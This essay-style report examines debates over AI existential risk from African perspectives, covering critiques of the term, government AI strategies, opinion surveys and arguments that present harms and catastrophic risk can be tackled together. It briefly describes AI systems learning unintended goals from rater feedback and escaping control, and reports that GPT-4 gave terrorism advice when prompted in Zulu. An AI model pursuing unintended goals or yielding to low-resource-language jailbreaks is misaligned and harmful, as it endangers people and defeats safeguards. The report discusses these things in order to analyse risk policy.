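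Singh and Vale give military, economic and environmental examples. They write that the United States and Israel use partly autonomous weapons in the Middle East, North Africa and the Horn of Africa, and a panel of United Nations experts reported that weapons able to "fire, forget and find" were used in Libya against retreating forces and supply convoys. In their economic example, Northern companies moved work abroad because labour there was cheap, and may take it back as robots and chatbots become cheaper still. They cite call centres in the Philippines, and a press report that companies used bots less than 10 per cent of the time before the Covid pandemic and almost 25 per cent by 2021. Both figures predate ChatGPT. On the environment, they expect AI to increase mining and electronic waste, much of which ends up in countries with lax rules. One study they cite is about Ghanaians who make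 their living by recycling such waste, which does some harm to their health.

The last step of the argument uses Nick Bostrom's category of "flawed realisation". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) lists it, alongside extinction, as one of four classes of existential risk. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature, but "in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale propose that this class should include a future in which humanity escapes the hostile superintelligence, or even gets a benevolent one, but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations in the process.

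Singh and Vale were doctoral candidates at Edinburgh and Leiden when they wrote this, so their criticism also comes from Northern institutions.

### Boring apocalypses

The idea that a society's condition matters as much as the blow comes from disaster research. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, apply it to existential risk. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard. It becomes a disaster only where buildings and institutions cannot withstand the shaking (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). They write the relation as a product:

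Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, but it shows that a modest hazard may be enough if the other two factors are large. A world that depends on a few staple crops is vulnerable to an engineered crop disease. Mass unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-made propaganda would not end humanity, but Liu and colleagues fear that they could damage international cooperation so badly that governments could not deal with climate change or dangerous biotechnology. They call such slow endings "boring apocalypses" and think they may be more likely than spectacular ones. The United Nations' disaster-reduction office has since used the approach in a 2023 report on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe, as *What could go wrong?*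 recounts.

Kuhlemann (2018), in *Sexy vs unsexy catastrophic risks*, suggests why people overlook slow dangers. "Sexy" risks get the funding and media coverage. In Singh and Vale's summary, they are easy to picture, belong clearly to some academic field, strike suddenly and involve technology. "Unsexy" risks develop gradually and have many causes, so people play them down or call them something else. This distinction may explain why some risks get more attention, but it doesn't establish which risks are larger.

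Singh and Vale get less support from this literature than they suggest. Liu and colleagues add new routes to catastrophe, but say they are not necessarily averse to Bostrom's definition of the outcome to avoid, the end or permanent ruin of *humanity*. Singh and Vale substitute a population for humanity, and that step needs its own argument. The framework can also be used against the people they want to defend. Liu and colleagues count social norms that promote high fertility as an existential vulnerability, and Kuhlemann's chief example of an unsexy risk is overpopulation. Africa has the highest birth rates of any continent, so a reader could conclude from these sources that Africans endanger humanity.

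### Collapse by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024), who signed both the extinction statement and FAccT's answer to it, works out the slow route for AI in more detail. The paper distinguishes two hypotheses. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down societies' resilience until some trigger, perhaps a minor one, causes a collapse from which they cannot recover.

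She illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and smaller countries must join an American or a Chinese bloc or face isolation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. People who no longer trust anything they hear obstruct the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though none of these problems alone would have destroyed civilisation.

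Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to Covid, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse might be global, but it doesn't explain why it would be permanent. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete global collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain why recovery would fail, and Kasirzadeh doesn't. She does allow a weaker reading, in which accumulating harms threaten a catastrophe that is not existential, and her scenario supports that reading much better.

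The slow route also departs less from Toby Ord's account than she implies. She quotes his description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reproduces a passage in which he also writes that climate change could be existential if our actions now make a later disaster nearly certain.

On the accumulative hypothesis, surveillance or unemployment in one region can matter existentially only by contributing to a global collapse. The ruin of one people would not count if the rest of the world were unaffected. An awkward consequence is that anyone who ranks present harms by their contribution to global collapse will tend to rank harms in rich countries above harms in Africa, since a blackout in New York would disrupt world markets more than a blackout in Nairobi.

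### Which examples fit

Bostrom sorts risks by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and by scope, from a single person to all, or almost all, future generations. An existential risk is at the far end of both scales. His definition and Ord's both require the loss to be permanent and to fall on humanity as a whole.

The loss of call-centre jobs meets neither condition. Losing a job in a country without unemployment insurance is grave, and Singh and Vale write that it threatens people's survival, but they give no figures for deaths or destitution, and labour markets can recover. Armed drones come closer on severity because they kill, but they would threaten the existence of a people only if someone used them to annihilate that people, and Singh and Vale describe nothing on that scale. Their main source on civilian casualties dates from 2012, when human crews flew armed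 drones by remote control, so it is unclear how many of those deaths can be attributed to AI. Environmental damage is the best of the three examples, since a ruined ecosystem may never recover and the damage crosses borders. For this damage to count as an existential risk from AI, though, AI would have to cause a large part of a global collapse. Singh and Vale argue only that AI will add to extraction and waste, and that the South will suffer most.

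Singh and Vale's proposal about flawed realisation is more convincing. Present misery cannot be an instance of it, because humanity is nowhere near technological maturity and nobody has shown that the misery is irremediable. But suppose that the owners of advanced AI one day live in abundance while half of humanity remains destitute, with no means of ever changing this. It would be strange to deny that such a civilisation was dismally flawed, and it could fall under Bostrom's own classification. Singh and Vale have identified a real possibility, though they do not show that it is coming about. Their use of the category is also awkward, since they read Bostrom's ideal of technological maturity as little more than the endless accumulation of capital.

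### The herders and the human race

Two invented cases can help show how much the label "existential" matters for deciding what to do first. In one, a mine for metals used in AI hardware will very probably take the grazing land of two million herders. In the other, AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone.

| | The herders lose their land | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Poverty for most, early death for 1 in 100 | Death |
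| Scope | 2 million people | 8 billion people, and all who would have come after them |
| Reversibility | Partial, while the land and the skills survive | None |
| Certainty | 90 per cent, judging by earlier mines | 0.1 per cent, with no past cases to check it against |

The mine's expected toll is 18,000 early deaths (2 million × 0.01 × 0.9) and the AI's is 8 million (8 billion × 0.001), not counting anyone unborn. But the 0.1 per cent is a guess. If the true figure is one in a million, the AI's expected toll falls to 8,000, which is lower than the mine's.

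The comparison also depends on how much people can reduce each danger. Suppose that a campaign for land rights would halve the chance of losing the land. In expectation, it would prevent 9,000 deaths and keep 900,000 people in their livelihoods. The same money spent on keeping AI under control would prevent as many expected deaths if it lowered the chance of extinction by slightly more than one in a million. Nobody knows how to measure so small a change, so people have to rely on judgement whether they prefer the AI project or reject it.

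Calling a risk "existential" does not change any of these calculations. Bostrom measures the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability, and the label covers only scope and severity. He ranks existential risks above all others when probability is held fixed, but the two cases differ in probability.

Reversibility is less clear-cut than the table suggests. If the herders scatter to the cities for two generations, their grandchildren may know neither the language nor the work. Returning the land would not restore them as a people, so their loss would be final. Someone is also taking the land, and on Segun's account of dignity, degrading people in this way is wrong regardless of the total harms and benefits. These are good reasons to help the herders first, and neither requires calling their loss an existential risk.

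### Whose loss counts

One argument for keeping the narrow meaning of "existential" is that regional ruin and extinction call for different policies. After a regional disaster, people elsewhere can send aid, take in refugees, prosecute the culprits and learn from the mistake. Nobody would be left to do this after extinction, so governments have to act beforehand, on weak evidence. If one word covers both, officials lose an easy way of telling them apart. They may also stop taking the term seriously if it is applied to harms such as call-centre redundancies.

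People who worry about extinction have had the same trouble with their own term "AI safety". In a conversation quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), Andrew Critch recalls that they used it as a euphemism for preventing human extinction. He was not sure this had been a mistake, because bad outcomes from AI were hard to discuss at all before 2018, but by 2020 he called the euphemism "a real problem".

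The reply is that the narrow term already reflects a choice about whose loss counts. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, points out that in 2002 Bostrom classed the annihilation of a people as a "local terminal risk", with several Native American nations as his example, so genocide is by definition not existential. He acknowledged that such events are tragic for their victims, but wrote that for humankind as a whole even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". By that standard, the German army's killing of most of the Herero, in what is now Namibia, was a local event. The chapter also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others dread from the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

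*Endgame Philosophy* goes further and argues that genocide satisfies Bostrom's definition because its perpetrators try to remove some ways of being human for ever, which permanently limits humanity's potential. This argument proves too much, because the death of any language also removes a way of being human for ever, and hardly anyone would call that an existential catastrophe for the species.

A better argument starts from the outcomes Bostrom does count as existential catastrophes. One of his four classes is permanent stagnation, which includes "plateauing", where humanity levels off, perhaps somewhat better off than today, and never comes near technological maturity. By this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if everyone lived in modest comfort for a million years, but not if humanity settled the galaxy after exterminating the Herero. This ranking is a contestable moral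 judgement about what humanity is for.

The judgement has practical consequences because Bostrom attaches a rule to the definition, which he calls "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a rule of thumb and grants that there are other moral ends, but a future in which a whole people had perished could still count as an OK outcome.

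Swoboda and colleagues propose restricting "existential" to extinction, which would at least stop modest comfort from counting as an existential catastrophe. Specialists also disagree about this restriction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers extinction a useful concept but one that does not cover all the cases of interest.

The African debate would be clearer if writers said whose existence is at stake. People already speak of an existential threat to a nation, and a threat can likewise be "existential for the herders" while the rest of humanity is in no danger. This usage would give Singh and Vale much of what they want, provided that a people's existence is in danger, which their example of the call centres does not show. For severe harms that fall short of that, a government has other tools, such as scaling its threshold for a catastrophe to the size of an African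 economy.

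## What African governments and publics say about AI risk

In 2026, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan use the line as an epigraph to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, their study of how African governments talk about AI. Abiy fears what will happen to Africans who go without AI, while the scholars Birhane, Gebru and Orembo object to what AI and its makers do to Africans. In that line, he does not mention extinction or specify which danger from AI he had in mind. He has influence beyond Ethiopia because he is also the African Union's Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health, as the Ethiopian News Agency reports in *Prime Minister Abiy Pledges Ethiopia’s Commitment to Sharing AI Experience Across Africa*.

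### The danger of being left out

In May 2025 Ethiopian Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed opened a continental meeting on AI in Addis Ababa. According to an African Union press release, he called AI "the engine of transformation" and said that Ethiopia had chosen not to remain among the "passive consumers of imported innovation". He also wanted Africans to own their data and build the infrastructure to hold it, so that they would depend less on foreign technology (ENA, *PM Says AI Can Drive Inclusive Prosperity in Africa*). CIO Africa's *Ethiopian PM pushes data sovereignty AI development at AU summit* reports that he also warned of digital exploitation.

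Birhane would agree with parts of this, since she too dislikes dependence on foreign companies and wants Africans to make their own tools. But she also rejects a business model that treats human behaviour as raw material, and would object to an African company that adopted it. Abiy's remedy is to adopt and build as much AI as possible. At the African Union summit in February 2026, he set out a plan to make Africa a global leader in AI (ENA, *Ethiopia Sets Sight on AI Leadership in Africa*, 2026).

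The policymakers' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Countries that use AI well will become much more productive.
2. AI can let poorer countries skip stages of development, much as mobile phones let them skip landlines.
3. A country that waits will fall further behind and depend on systems that others control.
4. So hesitation is a greater danger than the technology.

The second step has some empirical support in health care, agriculture and finance, as Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge. People outside Africa share the worry in the third step. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, American adults also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The conclusion is the weak point, because it compares two dangers without estimating either, and because a country can adopt AI quickly and still be harmed by it.

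Some Africans reject the argument at an earlier step because they doubt that AI will deliver what its enthusiasts promise, which is a different objection from fearing it. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu as saying that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks ordinary electricity. In the newspaper Addis Fortune, Yilma (2026) criticises Abiy's plans to open an "AI University" within months and train five million coders, although his government had earlier decided not to open any new universities. Yilma complains that policymakers increasingly treat AI as a "silver bullet" for old and complex problems.

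A leader could believe that AI might kill everyone and still follow the policymakers' advice. Africa accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, according to a newspaper report that Iluobe and Selvan cite. Keeping AI out of Ethiopian clinics would not make a dangerous system in California any safer, and Ethiopians would run the same risk without the benefit. Such a leader should instead use diplomacy to put pressure on the countries that build the most capable systems. A national plan for adopting AI can therefore leave out extinction even if the officials who wrote it think extinction is quite likely.

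At least three African governments, those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the November 2023 summit. It warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Signing a declaration takes little, and this one does not predict extinction, but the signatures show that the three governments were willing to treat catastrophic risk as their concern too.

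### What officials write and say

Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches and other statements from ten African governments and the African Union, and also read the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. They judged the texts too few, and too varied in length, language and type, to analyse by computer. Instead, they read each document in full and rated its tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety by hand. They also rated how specific each strategy's implementation plans were.

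They divide safety into two parts. "Proximate" safety covers the harms of existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" safety covers slower or larger dangers: a few states or companies gaining too much power, democratic oversight weakening, and advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare.

All fourteen strategies rate high on development. Nigeria's government connects AI with its goal of building a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to be the continent's AI hub. The speeches also rate high, except Morocco's, which rate medium. Attention to safety varies much more. When officials discuss risks, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and they say little about risks from increasingly capable frontier systems. Morocco is the main exception. Iluobe and Selvan judge that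 it has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI.

They offer a practical reason for the pattern. A deepfake has an identifiable victim, who may well be a politician, and existing laws on fraud or elections can be stretched to cover it. Power that slowly accumulates in foreign companies has no such victim, and a parliament cannot do much about it alone. Another explanation is that safety is a luxury that governments will fund once they have paid for hospitals and power stations. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but reply that disinformation and labour displacement are already happening, so governments cannot postpone dealing with them.

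The ratings are less precise than they look in the tables. There are only about three texts per source (thirty-five from eleven sources), so one unusual speech could change how a whole government appears. Iluobe and Selvan report no measure of agreement between coders, and a different reader might have rated some documents differently. They left out some material in languages they could not handle. They also chose statements mainly about AI, and ministers who speak at technology events are likely to be enthusiastic.

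They thank attendees of an Effective Altruism conference for inspiring some of their ideas, and they conclude that African governments should pay more attention to safety, above all to structural risks. These sympathies don't make their ratings wrong, but did give them reason to notice the absence of frontier risk and to call it a gap, whereas Gebru might consider it sensible.

A bigger difficulty is that the term "structural" is too broad. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that governments seem to give structural risks no attention. Yet they count concentrated power and technological dependence as structural risks. They also report that Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and the power of platforms as problems, and Abiy's speech in May 2025 was partly about dependence on foreign technology. The narrower worry that very capable systems might escape human control is nearly absent from the documents.

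### The scholars' concerns are missing too

In August 2025, Vincent Obia, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, reviewed fourteen AI strategies for mentions of the harms that critics of the AI industry most often raise (Obia 2025, *Africa's AI Policy Ambitions Ignore Energy, Climate and Labor Concerns*). Only six strategies mention energy concerns, although 85 per cent of the people in the world without electricity live in sub-Saharan Africa and many of the governments want more data centres. Three acknowledge that expanding AI harms the environment. Of these, only Senegal's proposes a remedy, which is to write AI's environmental effects into the country's environmental code.

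Twelve of the fourteen governments and bodies in his sample are also in Iluobe and Selvan's, though he read some strategies in draft and they may have read later editions. In the table below, the two safety columns give Iluobe and Selvan's ratings, and the last column gives his findings.

| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches | Energy or environmental costs in the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
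| Morocco | High | High | Outside the sample |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Energy |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Energy and environment |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Environment |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Energy |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Neither |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Neither |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Neither |
| Senegal | Low | No rating | Environment |
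| Egypt | Low | No rating | Energy |
| Mauritania | Low | No rating | Energy |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Neither |
| Benin | Low | No rating | Neither |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Outside the sample |

Governments that write more about safety are no more likely to write about energy or the environment. Among the strategies in both samples, three of the five that rate low on safety mention energy or the environment, as do four of the seven that rate higher. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that some governments are concerned about risk in general and others are not.

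Governments differ most sharply from the scholars on labour. Several strategies, including those of Egypt, Nigeria and Zambia, discuss jobs that automation may destroy and propose retraining. The strategies hardly mention the people who label data for AI companies, and only Kenya's describes their position. It says that many Kenyans who work in AI "remain stuck in bottom-of-pyramid and entry-level jobs" such as data annotation, and it names Sama, Richard Mathenge's former employer. Obia takes this as a sign that the government recognises the problem. But the sentence he quotes about Sama says only that Kenyans are already helping international companies to develop AI, a claim that could equally serve to attract investors. The strategy hints at better career progression but proposes nothing against exploitation.

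Ghana and Rwanda, by contrast, promote data labelling. Ghana's strategy includes it among the activities that will prepare young people for the future, and Rwanda hopes to start a local data industry with it. Obia attributes this to high unemployment, which makes governments welcome jobs even on bad terms. An official in Accra might answer that a poorly paid job is better than none. Segun would reply that degrading work is wrong even where the alternative is worse. A government could address both points by inviting the companies in and enforcing decent terms, but the strategies Obia read do not do this.

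Iluobe and Selvan, who want more attention to advanced AI, and Obia, who wants more attention to present harms, read mostly the same strategies, and each found their own concern missing. The strategies mostly discuss growth and hardly mention extinction, so attention to extinction cannot explain why they leave out labour.

Foreign involvement in African AI strategies bears on the claim that the extinction agenda is Northern. Obia reports that outside bodies helped with the strategies of Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. They included Germany's development agency, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the European Union and the former American aid agency. He fears that African officials may give too much weight to what such partners want. If Northern governments were pressing African ones to worry about extinction, these strategies should be among the likeliest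 to show it. Iluobe and Selvan rated five of the six, and those five range from low to medium-high on safety, much like the other strategies they rated. But British and Canadian aid did pay for the paper in which Segun and colleagues call for an African safety agenda.

### How Northern is the priority?

Africans have little part in the institutions that study the most capable models. No African state had a safety institute when Segun and colleagues wrote, and Kenya is the only African member of the international network of such institutes. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, Segun suggested at a webinar in September 2025 that Africa's perspective was missing because developers do not necessarily build their models with Africa in mind.

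These figures support the complaint that Africans have little say in how the world defines and tests AI safety. They are much weaker evidence of what Africans think about catastrophic risk, since a government may be absent because it finds the subject irrelevant, has no one to send or wasn't invited. At the same webinar, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, who has tested whether language models can design toxic substances, said: "I don't think we are taking this seriously enough." Proposals for an African safety institute come from people who want a larger part in AI safety work.

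Extinction is probably not a priority for Northern governments either. According to Pew Research Center, President Donald Trump has declared that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and that it is in a race for global dominance. Iluobe and Selvan call a leader who presents AI mainly as an engine of growth a "Development Champion", and the term would fit Trump fairly well. They say that Africa is not unique in putting adoption before governance. But they rated no Northern strategies, so their study cannot show whether African governments neglect frontier risk more than American or European ones do.

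Research on African journalism suggests that hopes about AI come from outside the continent at least as much as fears do. DW Akademie's *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026), a joint study with the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, describes AI as an underexplored and often misunderstood subject in both countries. Some stories are too positive about what AI can do for development, while negative ones focus on the extractive conduct of large technology firms or on disinformation. The negative stories share the critics' themes, and a reader could follow this coverage closely without hearing much about loss of control. The study also found that editors often resist reporters' proposals for stories on AI, perhaps because people in the media fear for their own jobs.

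*Hype and Western values are shaping AI reporting in Africa* (Daily Maverick, 2025) is the researchers' own summary of a larger study, which covers 724 articles from 26 English-speaking African countries. Its title states the main complaint. Hype can exaggerate dangers as well as benefits, so the finding does not show that only optimism about AI reaches Africa from the West. But Iluobe and Selvan also cite research on how large technology firms, which sell AI, shape policy by influencing which issues governments prioritise. If a belief's origin is a reason to distrust it, then African governments' enthusiasm for AI deserves as much suspicion as the fear of extinction.

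### What the public thinks

The best comparison of African and Northern opinion comes from surveys that Pew ran in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report whether people felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the United States, 50 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 39 per cent in Britain, 31 per cent in Kenya, 30 per cent in South Africa and 24 per cent in Nigeria. The lower African figures may not mean that Africans worry less.

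The gap shrinks when people who gave no answer are excluded. A fifth of Nigerians did not answer the question, nor did about a tenth of Kenyans and South Africans, compared with 2 per cent of Americans. Among those who did answer, 34 per cent of Kenyans, 33 per cent of South Africans and 30 per cent of Nigerians were mainly concerned. Germans are about as worried, at 29 per cent on the same basis, whereas Americans are unusually worried. In all three African countries, more people are mainly concerned than mainly excited, though in Nigeria the margin is only 24 per cent to 20 per cent of all respondents.

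Many respondents knew little about AI when they answered. In Kenya, 49 per cent had heard or read nothing at all about it, as had 34 per cent in South Africa and 32 per cent in Nigeria, compared with 5 per cent in the United States. Even among Kenyans under 35, only 14 per cent had heard a lot. Across the 25 countries, awareness rises with national income (the correlation is 0.81). Pew also interviewed Africans face to face, but Europeans mostly by telephone and Americans partly online, and people may answer differently depending on how they are interviewed.

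Poushter and colleagues also asked whom people trust to regulate AI. South Africans are more likely to trust China than the United States, which suggests that leading the field would not be enough to make an American safety agenda welcome everywhere.

Other surveys portray Africans as enthusiastic about AI. The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, questioned 61,316 people in 32 countries in August and September 2025. It found people in the Global South far more positive about adopting AI than people in the Global North, with Nigeria and Ghana standing out, according to TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa*. The headline figure is that 92 per cent of Nigerians and Ghanaians say AI matters daily. This does not conflict with Pew's figure, because someone can think AI matters every day and still dread it.

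Many young people also see opportunities in AI. The charity Restless Development and academics at Makerere and Cambridge surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten countries in Africa and South Asia, and nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve education and learning, the researchers write in Stuff. This fits the policymakers' argument better than the scholars'. But young people have more of their education ahead of them, and the figure includes respondents from South Asia.

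People can also be optimistic about AI and still think it a serious problem. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, about their main worries for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third named the development of AI, more than named immigration or energy security. That figure combines all 15 countries, most of which are outside Africa.

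Some of the public's worries are close to the scholars'. An Afrobarometer telephone survey in seven countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, found that most people are concerned about the security of their personal data online. APA News' *Africans are increasingly connected but digital security remains weak* adds that many do not know what tools could protect them. The survey was about the internet in general, and people who worry about stolen passwords do not necessarily object to companies training AI models on their messages.

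None of this shows what Africans think about extinction. Pew's questions cover awareness, concern and trust in regulators, and "more concerned than excited" could refer to unemployment, extinction or many other worries. Polls that ask an African public about extinction are hard to find, though one may exist. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* compiles 1,785 questions from 50 countries. Two of its groups of questions, containing eight questions in total, are about extinction. One group covers a single country and the other covers two. Agreement averages 54 per cent in one group and 28 per cent in the other, so the wording of a question could easily produce an apparent difference between continents where none exists.

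Without such a poll, nobody can say whether African publics fear extinction or dismiss it. Northern publics are not preoccupied with it. Respondents in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, and Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the public's main concerns are misinformation, lost jobs and data privacy, ahead of risks to human civilisation. The polls suggest that the extinction agenda is associated more with a group of specialists and executives, most of them in the North, than with the North as a whole.

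Better evidence may come soon, because Gallup is adding questions on attitudes to AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. In Gallup's trials, many people who had never used AI still gave reasoned answers, so the poll may still be useful where awareness is low. A question about extinction would have to explain the idea without suggesting the answer, and it would be most informative if pollsters used the same wording in Nairobi and San Francisco.

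## The reply that both agendas can be pursued together

Some African researchers who want African governments to take catastrophic risk more seriously also accept much of the critics' argument about power and exploitation. They hold the compatibility view, that people can work on present harms and catastrophic risk together and that the work often helps with both. Cecil Abungu, a Cambridge doctoral student who coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group, co-wrote four of the main papers on this side.

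Nobody denies that one person can worry about both present harms and existential risk. The disagreement is about priorities when resources are limited, as when a ministry has only one AI specialist and must decide what she works on. Defenders of pursuing both agendas make four arguments: Africans face dangers that they did not create, the two kinds of harm have common causes, some remedies reduce both, and governments that stay away from safety talks leave others to write the rules.

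### Dangers made elsewhere

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) start from the weaknesses of the countries that AI will reach. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They describe six ways these systems could harm the Global South.

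Like Singh and Vale, they think that firms in rich countries may take back the work they sent abroad, starting with telemarketing and IT support and moving on to factory work as robots improve. Foreign backers and smugglers can supply militias with AI weapons, as both already do with drones, so militias will not need to build their own. A dictator now depends on soldiers, whose consciences may stop them from firing on a crowd, and replacing them with machines he controls would make such a refusal less likely. Chatbots that pass for friends could manipulate their users, especially where people trust technology. Models trained mostly on Western text could carry Western norms into every office that adopts them.

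The sixth danger is mass death. Developers train a system partly by rewarding behaviour that human raters approve of. Raters sometimes approve of the wrong behaviour by mistake, so the system may learn a goal that nobody intended. Abungu and colleagues then follow the usual loss-of-control argument, up to human extinction. They think it would be particularly unjust for a technology to cause mass death in countries that neither built it nor gained most from it. They also write that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in the traditions of many Southern communities. Gebru had asked for reasoning of this kind, but Abungu and colleagues give it only one sentence and one reference, a 1955 source on southern Africa.

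They think national rules offer little protection, because people can get round a block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location, and a model may run in data centres in another country. As far as they knew in December 2024, no regulator in the Global South had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They therefore want Southern governments to act while companies are still developing these systems, by appointing expert study groups, covering the subject in national policy and forming coalitions to press AI companies and Western states.

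This is a good answer to the charge that the agenda is Northern, because people have reason to care about dangers that reach them from elsewhere, whoever first studied them. Birhane could accept five of the six dangers with little change, since they extend dependence, repression and cultural domination further into the future. The evidence is thinner for some dangers than for others. On manipulation, Abungu and colleagues cite surveys of trust in technology and studies of who believes misinformation, but no test in which a chatbot tried to manipulate anyone in these countries.

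A critic can accept all this and still argue that, if national rules can do little about a model trained in California, officials should spend their time where they do have power. Kenya, for example, can send an inspector into an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Abungu and colleagues do not say what a coalition could offer or withhold to make AI companies listen, and Orembo reports that in Geneva in July 2026 a Pakistani delegate was still complaining that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. The best reply is that diplomacy takes few extra resources, since a delegate who is already in Geneva can raise loss of control without taking an inspector off the job. Exposure to a danger is therefore a strong reason for African governments to speak up about it, but a weaker reason to spend much on it at home.

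### Common roots

Brauner and Chan argued in 2023 that present harms and extinction risk have the same causes. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, find that both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. In Africa, concentrated power is another shared cause. Research ICT Africa traces biased systems, the extraction of African data and interference in elections partly to a design process based mostly in the Global North.

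Segun and colleagues apply this idea in their classification of African AI risks, which lists present and future dangers together in each of three categories taken from the International AI Safety Report of 2025. Malicious use covers election deepfakes, voice-cloning fraud and police surveillance. Malfunction covers bias and unreliability, as when a power cut stops a diagnostic tool mid-task. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and include electronic waste and Zigi, a customer-service chatbot at the telecoms company MTN that has reduced the need for call-centre staff.

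Surveillance is the clearest example of a cause the two agendas share. Ugandan police say that facial-recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists point to the government's human-rights record. Abungu and colleagues imagine later versions of the same practice, in which software agents track dissidents continuously and armed machines put down protests. Much the same institutions protect people at each stage: courts that can block the practice, regulators that can inspect the system, and journalists who can report what they find. A country that builds these institutions to protect today's protesters will also have them if a far more durable tyranny becomes possible.

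Language connects the two agendas even more closely. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) note that language models make more false claims in African languages than in English. Their safeguards are also weaker in those languages, and GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. Both problems arose because developers had paid too little attention to these languages. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may refuse such requests, but the case shows how neglecting to test models in African languages can cause both an everyday injustice and a security risk.

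However, some present harms and some existential risks do not share a cause. A moderator in Nairobi earns little because jobs are scarce and the contract is cheap, and paying her properly would not make the model easier to control. A company with honest managers and strict supervision could still fail to specify the goal of a very capable system, because nobody knows how to do so reliably.

A remedy for one danger sometimes makes another worse. Segun and colleagues note that models adapted to local data are more likely to be accurate and less likely to be biased, and they refer readers to work on how African developers can adapt open-source models. Because anyone can download and modify these models, using them also reduces dependence on foreign companies. But they also warn that Boko Haram, al-Shabaab and similar groups could use open-source AI to spread propaganda and hide from the police.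 Better accountability would not remove this conflict, because terrorists can download and modify the same models that African start-ups use.

### Four questions inside two words

People who treat the agendas as rivals often call one "near-term" and the other "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these words run together four things about which researchers can differ:

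- **Capabilities:** whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to study harms of every size or mainly the largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near on one scale and distant on another. Some cases from the African debate show this, though the entries are rough judgements.

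| | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator's trauma | Current | Immediate, sometimes lasting | Fairly high | Severe for a limited number of people |
| Credit scoring that keeps informal workers poor for a generation | Current | Decades | Medium | Large |
| Weapons advice obtained in a neglected language | Current or somewhat better | Immediate | Medium | Possibly very large |
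| AI-run repression that citizens cannot overthrow | More advanced | Decades or longer | Low | Very large |
| Loss of control of a highly capable system | Much more advanced | Permanent | Low | Everyone |

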